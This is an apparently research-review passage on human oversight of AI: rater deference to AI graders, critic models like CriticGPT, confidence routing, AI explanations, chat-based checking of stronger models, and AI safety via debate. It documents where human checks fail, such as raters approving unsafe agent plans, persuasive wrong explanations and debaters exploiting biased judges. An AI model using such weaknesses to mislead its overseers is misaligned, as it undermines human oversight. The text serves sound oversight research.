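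Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh grade makes an AI seem competent, and that teachers then defer to it. They have weaker evidence for this explanation than for the effect itself. They asked teachers about the grader's ability only after the teachers had given their own grades, so the teachers may partly have been justifying those grades. On average, teachers also rated the AI as less able than the human colleague, whether the grade they saw was harsh or lenient. This fits poorly with the idea that they deferred to the AI because they thought it was better.

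People can give a machine's judgment too little weight and still put in less effort because of it. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found both effects in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants responded too weakly to the AI's predictions, which the researchers attribute mainly to participants' overconfidence in their own judgment. They also put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. A reviewer who claims not to trust the model may therefore still check its most confident labels least.

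## Giving raters an AI assistant to check answers

An AI assistant can find evidence about another model's answer or point out its faults, rather than fill in the label for the rater. For example, a user asked ChatGPT for a Python function that would open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with that name. A second model pointed out that another folder whose name starts the same way would also pass the check. A rater could easily miss this flaw but can confirm it quickly once someone mentions it.

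The method assumes that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes giving raters this help but warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant.

### Models that write critiques

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained GPT-3-style language models to criticise summaries. Raters listed as many faults in a summary as they could, either alone or with up to eight critiques from a model. Those with critiques found about 50% more faults. Some summaries contained a flaw that their human author had planted, and raters found it 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without.

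The people who wrote these misleading summaries also judged whether the raters' criticisms were valid. They accepted 71% of criticisms from raters with help and 73% from raters without it, so the critiques did not make raters much less selective. But raters with help wrote more criticisms, which raised the number of invalid ones from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

Better fault-finding did not clearly improve comparisons between two answers. In an earlier trial, Saunders and colleagues treated the combined judgment of five unaided people as correct. By this standard, critiques written by people made a single rater significantly more accurate, but the gains from model-written critiques were small enough to be due to chance. But the standard may have hidden some of the benefit. If a critique revealed a fault that the five people had missed, a rater who took it into account would have been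 marked wrong.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to computer code. The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and then rate critiques of the altered code. They used the ratings to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review.

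CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more invented ones. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than contractors reported when working alone. The contractors often deleted comments but added them less often. They prevented some commission errors by removing false alarms, but did little about bugs that CriticGPT had missed.

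McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater saw the critique and reviewed the answer. The second rater agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating in only 24% of these cases, so raters did not accept every report as serious. In a separate test without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is biased in the critic's favor because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. Without an answer key, it is also unclear how many of the accepted problems were real.

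### Faults that the assistant misses

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested whether an AI review makes people overlook other problems. They planted 48 issues in 12 small programs, and 29 developers reviewed the code. Developers did some reviews from scratch and started others from a review by GPT-4. In a third condition, the researchers gave developers a complete list of the planted issues and presented it as AI-generated.

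On average, developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised. They found a median of 50% of the planted issues with or without GPT-4's review, although the reviews already mentioned 42% of them on average. If developers had searched as thoroughly as usual and their findings were independent of GPT-4's, they would have found about 71% (the 42%, plus half of the remaining 58%).

The developers' comments suggest that starting from GPT-4's review narrowed their attention, which fits a pattern of omission errors. Across 24 reviews in each condition, developers working alone commented on 484 different lines of code, while those who started from GPT-4's review commented on 371 and mostly stayed near the places it had flagged. On its own, the lack of improvement may also have another explanation, that GPT-4 found the same easy issues people would have found anyway.

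The AI review did not save time either. Even developers with the complete list took about as long as those working alone, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests (proposed code changes) with a similar result. Developers acted on many automated comments, but the requests took longer to close on average.

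More recent AI reviewers still miss many faults. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a test on Python projects, the best systems caught about a third of known defects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial tool, made useful comments 78.0% of the time but detected only 8.1% of the defects. Someone who judged it by its comments would have good reason to trust it and little sign of how many defects it had missed. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) combined reviews from different models, but an automatic check matched the combined reviews to only 56.7% of the planted errors.

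*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared reviews of the instruction files that developers write for AI agents. In 109 of 139 AI-written files that both people and AI had reviewed, people raised a concern that the AI had missed. The AI reviewers commented more on formatting and broken references, while people more often noticed that something was missing. A rater who followed the AI's comments would therefore focus on the problems that least needed a person's judgment. However, none of these three studies measured how people perform with the AI's help.

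A rater who sees only an assistant's verdict can also miss concerns the assistant raised. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on software fixes that looked plausible but were wrong. In 163 reviews, the model described a specific concern about how the code worked but still passed the fix.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

Jain and colleagues studied when to ask a person and what to show them. They used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the study treated their majority verdict as correct.

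The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check facts. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs. They used the most common verdict as the AI's answer and the share of outputs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence.

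The AI was right 87.7% of the time on the full set, compared with 75.1% for individual crowd workers. Its confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, so Jain and colleagues accepted its verdict when its confidence was above 62% and gave the other 280 sentences to people. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while majority votes of crowd workers were right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority votes for these sentences gained about 30 correct verdicts and raised accuracy on the full set to 89.3%.

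Routing by confidence means that nobody reviews the verdicts the AI gives confidently. Judging by the figures, the AI probably made about 236 errors on the full set. About 111 were among the 280 uncertain sentences, and the other 125 or so were among the 1,638 verdicts that no person checked. More than half of the errors would therefore never reach a person, however good the raters were. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the method might do slightly worse on new ones.

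Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes a less strict division of work. An AI rates every item and people rate a sample, with more human ratings for the types of item where the AI's ratings are less predictable. If the sample also includes some items the AI seems sure about, developers can estimate how many of those it gets wrong.

### What the assistant should show

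Jain and colleagues tested whether raters do worse with help from an AI that is less accurate than they are. They divided crowd workers into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without the assistant, and eight saw different parts of its output, from search results alone to everything including its confidence. The last group saw two full outputs without confidence scores, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

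The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences for five of the groups. The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row.

| What raters saw | Correct when the AI's verdict was right | Correct when the AI's verdict was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change | 68.7% |
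| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
| Two opposed outputs | No significant change | No significant change | 64.9% |

Quotations with search results were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. Reasoning with verdicts helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out. This happened even though all the aided groups had read warnings that the assistant could be misleading. Every form of help also slowed raters down.

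It is less clear whether a verdict without the reasoning is harmful. A verdict with a confidence score significantly reduced accuracy when the AI was wrong, while a verdict alone did not. But one of the groups without a significant effect had an estimated effect almost as large as that of a verdict with a confidence score, so the experiment is weak evidence that a verdict alone is safe.

The raters who saw the quotations never saw the AI's verdict, and the quotations may have been sound even when the verdict was wrong. The experiment therefore does not show that raters can resist misleading quotations.

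Raters who saw two opposed outputs may have ignored them. They had twice as much text to read as any other group, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue for both sides. The experiment is therefore a poor test of debate as an oversight method.

### Explanations that are convincing but wrong

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found a similar pattern with an older model, GPT-3.5. They asked 80 crowd workers to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. One group saw passages from Wikipedia, another saw the model's explanation of why a claim was true or false, a third saw both, and a fourth saw one explanation arguing that the claim was true and one arguing that it was false. The model's verdicts were right 78% of the time.

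| What workers saw | Correct when the explanation was right | Correct when the explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| An explanation for each side | 73% | 56% |

Workers who saw a wrong explanation did worse than chance. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted the model because they knew nothing about the topic. Checking a claim took about 1.0 minute with explanations and 2.5 minutes with passages, and overall accuracy was almost the same (74% and 73%). A developer who looked only at speed and average accuracy would choose the explanations.

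When workers did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. For example, the model labeled as false a claim about where a man had died and been buried, but then gave details that supported the claim. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, explanations that made the error visible also helped people.

Adding the passages to the explanation did not solve the problem. Workers with both took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than those with passages alone, but seemed to be less accurate when the explanation was wrong (43% compared with 54%). They should have been faster if they had accepted the explanation merely to save effort, so the result fits anchoring better. They apparently read the evidence but still moved towards the model's answer. But each group of 16 people made only about 70 judgments on claims with wrong explanations, so the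 difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

Showing workers explanations for both sides reduced over-reliance. Compared with a single explanation, it raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when that explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when it was right. Workers could no longer copy the answer and often chose whichever side seemed more convincing. Overall, they did no better than workers given the passages.

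A critique can influence raters in a similar way without giving a verdict. In a very small test for *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people used the same AI critique to rate a research paper and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are weak evidence, but the narrow spread resembles the extra agreement among raters who see the same suggested labels.

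### When raters get better

Jain and colleagues next combined routing with the most successful form of help, which was showing people search results and quotations. They collected more ratings made with this help to take majority votes. On the 280 uncertain sentences, these votes were right 84.5% of the time. Using them in place of the unaided votes raised accuracy on the full set from 89.3% to 91.3%.

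The quotations may not account for all of this gain. The unaided votes came from the first round of the study, and people who had taken part before could join the new round. The researchers acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the high accuracy.

A later round supports this suspicion. Unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of the full set, up from 75.1%, and on 74.1% of the uncertain sentences, up from 67.3%. Their result on the uncertain sentences was about as good as that of earlier raters who had quotations. Routing with unaided majority votes reached 90.3%, and adding quotations raised this to only 90.5%, so the assistant now provided almost no benefit.

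Showing raters the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence, the most leading form of help, now lowered their individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The AI was still right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so following it could reduce raters' accuracy more once their own judgment had improved. Practised raters may also have become better at finding evidence themselves, which would explain why the quotations no longer helped. However, Jain and colleagues did not decide who practised, so some of the improvement could reflect which raters chose to return.

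A bonus for accuracy did not have the same effect as practice. In a separate test, raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they were right at least 80% of the time. Those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. In the maze experiments, by contrast, higher rewards reduced over-reliance. Checking a fact on the web may be so hard that extra effort doesn't reliably reveal the error.

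All these results come from crowd workers doing one fact-checking task with an assistant built on a long-outdated model. Experts might gain less from quotations, as the practised raters did, but quotations might help them more with questions that take much longer to research.

### Whether the pair beats the AI alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people did better with AI than alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* = 0.64). But people working with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

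When people were better than the AI at a task, the two working together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One group of researchers found both results with the same experimental design. In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

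This helps explain why routing mattered in the fact-checking study. On the full set, raters with the assistant's help were still less accurate than the AI. Routing gave them only the sentences on which people were more accurate than the AI, and the quotations increased that advantage.

Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average in the 106 experiments. They could still have affected raters, because an explanation that helps when the AI is right and misleads when it is wrong can leave the average almost unchanged.

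The pattern also appears with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 more recent papers. People again did better with AI than alone (*g* = 0.53), but the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from the 171 of 1,955 comparisons that also tested the AI alone. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the studies also differed in other ways that could explain this.

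*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) proposes dividing the rating work between experts and an AI. Experts decide what information a good answer must contain, and the AI only checks whether each answer contains it. This avoids asking people under time pressure to review the AI's judgments, which Dietz expects them to approve too readily. The AI can still be wrong about whether an answer contains the required information.

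Raters may also use explanations better if they find out which of their judgments were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the studies in the 2024 review. When people saw explanations but weren't told the correct answers, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When people saw explanations and were told the answers, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.30), though its uncertainty range included zero. None of the studies randomly varied whether people received this feedback. Such feedback is hard to provide in ordinary rating work, where developers often ask for a judgment because they don't know the correct answer themselves.

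## Questioning or researching a stronger model's answer

Raters can also check an answer themselves by questioning the model that gave it or looking up its claims. Bowman and colleagues tried questioning in a 2022 experiment meant to show that sandwiching was practical. People who chatted with an unreliable model answered more questions correctly than either the model alone or people without it. Recchia and colleagues later examined how those people had succeeded, then ran two experiments with less encouraging results.

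### The 2022 chat experiment

Bowman and colleagues used two kinds of four-option questions. The first came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in subjects from law to sociology, and often required specialist knowledge. The second came from QuALITY, a reading test based on texts of about 5,000 words, and a five-minute limit kept people from reading the whole text. The model, a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, had the full text. Participants could ask it anything and could reset the conversation, which wiped its memory of earlier answers.

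| | Exam questions | Timed reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |

The gains are large, but each figure for people comes from only four participants. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each task for scoring too high without the model (84% and 89%), because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which raters seldom do. They seem to have learned little from this feedback, since their accuracy with the model rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves.

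The participants described some sensible ways of testing the model. Some asked for individual facts before asking for an answer, so that a false answer would not influence them. Others reset the conversation and asked the model about each option in a separate true-or-false question, looking for contradictions. In the reading task, participants asked for quotations and searched the text for them.

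These methods could still fail if the model repeated its error in a new conversation. One question was which leadership style had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and two colleagues. The correct answer was authoritarian leadership. In separate conversations, a participant asked the model whether the answer was laissez-faire and whether it was authoritarian. The model answered "false" both times, explaining plausibly that people work harder when they have a say, and the participant chose democratic leadership.

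The model also made people more confident than they should have been. On exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, exceeding their accuracy of 75.4%. The combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 exam questions, but was right on only 81% of them.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts of these conversations. On exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.52 messages before giving a right answer and 5.60 before giving a wrong one. They were most accurate when they sent none. The transcripts of a replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern (3.61 and 5.80 messages). In the reading task, accuracy did not vary with the length of the conversation.

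Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the exam questions themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not. A person and a model working this way could outperform either one alone, even if the person never judged whether the model's arguments were sound.

By a rough calculation, this strategy could account for the whole result. Suppose people either know an answer or guess among the four options. To score 57.2% alone, they must know about 42.9% of the answers and guess a quarter of the rest correctly. If they instead accept the model's answer on the other 57.1%, and it is right on 57.2% of those, they score 42.9 + 0.572 × 57.1, or about 75.6%. The observed score was 75.4%. For the reading questions, where people could check the model's claims against the text, the same calculation gives 72.0%, almost five points below the observed 76.8%.

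Such a close match must be partly luck. The model was probably less accurate on questions people could not answer themselves, which would lower the prediction, while good questioning would raise it. The message counts do not show that questioning the model did any harm, because hard questions lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, and the reanalysis reports no adjustment for difficulty. Someone who simply deferred to the model would need only one message, not four or five. Participants may have tried to test the model on questions they could not answer, and learned little from doing so.

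The strategy becomes less useful as models improve. Let *k* be the share of answers a person knows and *p* the model's accuracy. If the person's knowledge is independent of the model's errors, the person knows the answer and the model gets it wrong on a share *k*(1 − *p*) of questions, so the strategy raises the model's score by that amount. With *k* at 43%, the gain is 18 percentage points for a model that is right 57% of the time, 4 points at 90% and 0.4 points at 99%. At any accuracy, the person accepts every model error on questions they can't answer themselves.

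It is also optimistic to assume that people's errors are independent of the model's, because a better model has probably already learned most of what ordinary people know. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared the errors of GPT-5-mini with those of more than 420 people on questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. The model was right 68.9% of the time, and majority votes of unaided people were right 49.9% of the time. If the errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right and the model wrong on about 15.5% of questions, but the actual figure was 8.9%. The majority vote was therefore right on fewer than three in ten of the questions that the model got wrong, compared with half of the questions overall.

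Even that 8.9% is hard to use, because someone has to recognise which questions are in it. Xu and colleagues chose between the person's answer and the model's according to how confident each was, and gained only 0.4 percentage points over the model alone. The study was far too small to distinguish this gain from zero.

### Chatting with a model that is usually right

For their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose topics that most people would know little about. They recruited 192 people through Prolific and gave each of them four questions with two possible answers, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person received three questions that the model had already answered correctly and one that it had answered wrongly.

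Participants first gave their own answer as a probability, then chatted with GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and gave a final probability. They spent a median of about seven minutes on each question and could not search the web. In the instructions, they were told that the assistant was usually but not always right and were taught the questioning methods that Bowman and colleagues' participants had recommended.

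People's accuracy rose from 55% before the chat to 71% afterwards, but the model alone scored 75%. The average probability people gave to the model's original answer rose from 53% to 81%. It rose less when that answer was wrong, so people could partly tell right answers from wrong ones. For someone who began at 50%, the average change would have raised the probability to about 82% when the model was right and 69% when it was wrong.

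The model's original answer was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, one for each participant. People ended with the right answer on 72 of these, fewer than the 96 expected from tossing a coin. On the other 576, where the model was originally right, they ended with the wrong answer about 100 times. People using the model did worse than the model alone because they abandoned more right answers than they corrected wrong ones. The model sometimes changed its answer during a chat, which may have led people to abandon some of those right answers.

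In 20 of the 72 successes, GPT-3.5 helped by arguing for the correct answer during the chat, despite having got the question wrong beforehand. Another 12 did not result from questioning. In six of those, people had learned nothing useful from the model, and in most of the others they seemed to have entered the opposite of what they meant. In the remaining 40, people had got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. By this count, questioning exposed or corrected about one in five of the model's errors.

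Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a model that is consistently wrong or deceives competently. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that a model's answers can also steer a person's follow-up questions. A person who asks only about points the model has raised may never discover a point it left out.

Half the participants were told of a possible £6 bonus, which made no significant difference. The bonus depended on whether GPT-3.5 became at least 10 percentage points more accurate on other questions when it imitated the participant's way of questioning, not on whether the participant answered correctly. Nobody earned it. One participant's unusually long chats came close, raising the model's accuracy from 75% to 84.9%, apparently because they led it to reconsider its first answer. This was the best result from 192 people, so luck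 may also have played a part.

### Reading an argument for each answer

Half the participants in this experiment also read two arguments before chatting, one for each answer. The arguments were meant to counter confirmation bias by making people consider the alternative. Recchia and colleagues attribute them to GPT-4 in their main text but to GPT-3.5 in an appendix.

Overall accuracy after the chat was 73% for people who read the arguments and 69% for those who did not, but the two groups' improvement did not differ significantly in the planned test. Only the group without arguments did significantly worse than the model.

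On questions where the model's original answer was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than the others. The researchers had not planned this test before they saw the data, and each person faced only one such question, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone (*p* < 0.001).

The arguments seem to have worked partly by making people less willing to follow the model in general. Someone who began 50% confident in the model's answer would have moved to about 74% after reading the arguments and 83% without them. A general loss of trust should also make people miss some right answers, as happened when Si and colleagues showed people explanations for both sides. Recchia and colleagues found no such loss of accuracy, but people who had read both arguments gave worse probabilities overall, probably because they were less confident in a model that was usually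 right.

### Twenty minutes of web research

The second experiment gave people more time and an independent source of evidence. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers $17.50 per question to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. For each question, participants gave an initial probability, read an answer with reasoning from GPT-4 (the June 2023 version), and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a final probability. GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly.

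Half of them also saw six suggestions from GPT-4 for checking its answer. One question, for example, asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two options used different verbs, and GPT-4 suggested looking up the exact meaning of each.

The suggestions did not help. People who saw them were right 73% of the time and people who didn't were right 74% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. When the model was wrong, the two groups were about equally accurate and moved towards its answer by about the same amount. When the model was right, people who saw the suggestions moved towards its answer less than people who didn't.

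The quality of the suggestions may be one reason. Subject experts reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong. Each question had at least one suggestion that seemed likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, but this was true of only 39% of all the suggestions and 55% of those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority. Someone who worked through the list would have spent much of the 20 minutes on suggestions that were unlikely to reveal the error.

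More troublingly, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. The same was true of the last 39 participants, who earned an extra $15 for nearly every correct answer. Many participants said they had found nothing that contradicted the model. One wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the answer must be right.

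Recchia and colleagues also had ten people research the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as the people who saw the answers. But their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for people who saw the answers without the suggestions. Two of the ten scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than any of the 106, while two others scored 50% and 58.3%. Someone who always accepted GPT-4's answer would score 75%, so the narrow spread of scores around 74% is consistent with most people following it most of the time. Seeing the model's answers may have raised the scores of the weakest participants and lowered those of the strongest. This is only tentative evidence, because the group had just ten people and Recchia and colleagues did not assign them to it at random.

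### Bias, trust or lack of skill

Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to confirmation bias. One alternative explanation is sensible trust. Participants in both experiments knew that the model was usually right. Accepting all of its answers would have given them a score of 75%, but their averages were between 71% and 74%. If the only aim was a high score, they trusted the model slightly too little. One participant, who had not understood the legal sources, leaned towards the model's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct". That is a reasonable way to answer a question, but it provides no check on the model.

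Sensible trust can even explain why someone would become more confident in a wrong answer after a search that finds nothing against it. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 75 of them right, and research exposes one in five of the wrong answers but never casts doubt on a right one. Research will then expose 5 of the 25 wrong answers and find nothing against the other 95 answers. Since 75 of those 95 are right, confidence in each of them should rise from 75% to 79%, including the 20 that are wrong.

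But average confidence across the 25 wrong answers should still fall, to about 63%, because it should drop to zero for 5 of them and rise to 79% for the other 20. With other numbers too, if people weigh their findings correctly, research should lower their average confidence in wrong answers, or at worst leave it unchanged. In the experiment it rose, so sensible trust doesn't fully explain the result. People apparently took the lack of a contradiction as stronger evidence than it was, or counted support for some of the model's claims as support for its conclusion.

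The average covers only 12 wrong answers. GPT-4 may have got those questions wrong because most written sources on them are misleading, in which case the same sources could mislead an unbiased researcher. Some people may also have trusted the model too little at first and come to trust it more during their research, for reasons unrelated to what they found.

Lack of skill must also have played a part. A layperson reading about exceptions to the hearsay rule may not recognise the sentence that refutes the model. People's confidence can then grow in the same way without any wish to confirm a belief, if they don't realise how little their search could have revealed. But lack of skill cannot easily explain everything, because the ten people who worked without the model reached 73% by searching the web. People who also had the model's answers, which were right 75% of the time, reached only 74%,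 when they should have been able to do better unless the two sources were nearly always wrong on the same questions.

Whether these results show automation bias depends on how one defines it. Participants made commission errors whenever they adopted a wrong answer from the model. But unlike the pilots with the false engine alarm, who skipped the checking, the freelancers spent 20 minutes on it and came away more convinced. Neither experiment presented the same answers as the work of a human expert, so the results cannot show whether people trusted the answers more because they came from a machine. Confirmation bias describes the second experiment better, though testing for it would require a group that researched each question before seeing the model's answer.

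Either label fits the chat experiment less well. Participants had no outside source and little knowledge of their own, so any evidence against the model had to come from the model itself. Many probably had no better option than to defer to it.

### Newer models

GPT-3.5 and the 2023 version of GPT-4 are now several generations old. In the closest studies with newer models, researchers gave people a model's proposed answers and measured how many of its errors those people caught. These studies did not repeat the free chats or the web research.

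Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, only on questions where the model was least confident. On the 122 of these questions that they used for testing, people's majority votes rose from 28.4% correct to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could be chance. People did not get worse in those cases, but they had little accuracy to lose on such hard questions. They also tended to fix on the first answer shown and disregard the second, even when the second was correct.

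For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including possible lies by AI models, unsafe plans by AI agents and factual questions. Some raters saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, each with a reason. Others worked with Google's Gemini, which divided the question into smaller ones and left the uncertain parts to the rater. Both forms of help changed overall accuracy very little, but they greatly reduced the share of the model's errors that raters caught.

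| Form of help | Correct overall | Correct when the model was right | Correct when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% to 61.7% | Up 7.3 points | 36.7% to 20.6% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 62.5% to 64.5% | Up 11.5 points | 36.2% to 21.8% |

The figures compare the most common answer of three raters with and without help. Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the change. They also judged whether "the model was wrong" from answers it gave separately, which were not always the ones raters saw. Raters using Gemini often had little left to do. On questions about cultural knowledge, it had already filled in 96% of the smaller answers.

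The results with Sonnet also show that people can choose a model's wrong answer without deferring to its preference. The candidates appeared in random order, and raters could not see which one Sonnet ranked highest. When Sonnet's favourite was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time in the test about lies, and 16% of the time in a test about reading people's emotions in conversation. Choosing at random would have given at least 33%, so the wrong answer, or the reason given for it, must have looked better to the raters too.

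Raters without help correctly judged 89.7% of unsafe plans by AI agents. Accuracy on these plans fell to 81.2% with help from Sonnet and 84.9% with help from Gemini, while accuracy on safe plans rose. Raters with a model's help were more likely to call a plan safe, including when it was unsafe.

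## Judging a debate between models

A person who questions a single model can save effort by accepting its answer. In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, so a judge who wants to defer must still decide which one to believe. Each debater also has an incentive to expose the other's errors, so the judge may learn of a flaw they would not have found alone.

Showing people a case for each side has had mixed results. It reduced over-reliance in Si and colleagues' study, but raters in the Google DeepMind study may have ignored the two opposing outputs. In a full debate, the two sides also respond to each other.

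### Why the truth might win

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models to play a debate game. Two debaters each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one debater's win is the other's loss.

One of their examples is a debate about how many primes there are below a million. One debater claims there are 80,000, but there are 78,498. The judge can add and can check whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to count all the primes. The opponent asks the debater for a separate count for each half of the range. The two counts must add up to 80,000, so at least one is wrong, and the opponent disputes that half. They then repeat the process on the disputed half. After about 20 steps, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can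 check.

Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to fairly quick calculations (polynomial time) can settle any problem in a very large class, PSPACE. Without a debate, the same judge could only check answers to problems in NP, a class that most computer scientists believe is much smaller. But the judge in the proof is an algorithm that never makes a mistake.

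For human judges, the proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, models that practise against each other should learn that honesty is the best way to win. But a refutation works only if the judge recognises it. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether it fits one's existing beliefs rather than by its logic. If a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the judge may reject even a sound correction.

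Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe debate as an amplifier. If a judge is willing to reconsider, debate could reduce the judge's bias, because an honest debater can point it out. But debaters could learn to exploit a judge who ignores unwelcome evidence, which would make the verdicts worse. Irving and Askell suspect that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it, but they do not know whether people are above it.

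In one of the researchers' own informal trials, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science in front of a layperson, who believed the one who was lying. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert did not realise this and so never corrected it. In the next trial, the researchers let a judge ask questions during the debate.

### Experiments with long stories

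*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports the earliest of the experiments with human judges. People who knew a long text wrote one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole text were no more accurate with both arguments than without them.

In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), professional writers added a reply to each argument. Sixteen judges had up to five minutes for each judgment and could look at the text and selected extracts from it. They answered correctly 72.2% of the time with the arguments and replies and 74.8% of the time without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When Parrish and colleagues gave the judges a stronger reason to abstain if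 unsure, the judges answered wrongly 13% to 14% of the time in both conditions. Debate may have added little because the judges could consult the text themselves and had to spend some of their five minutes reading the arguments.

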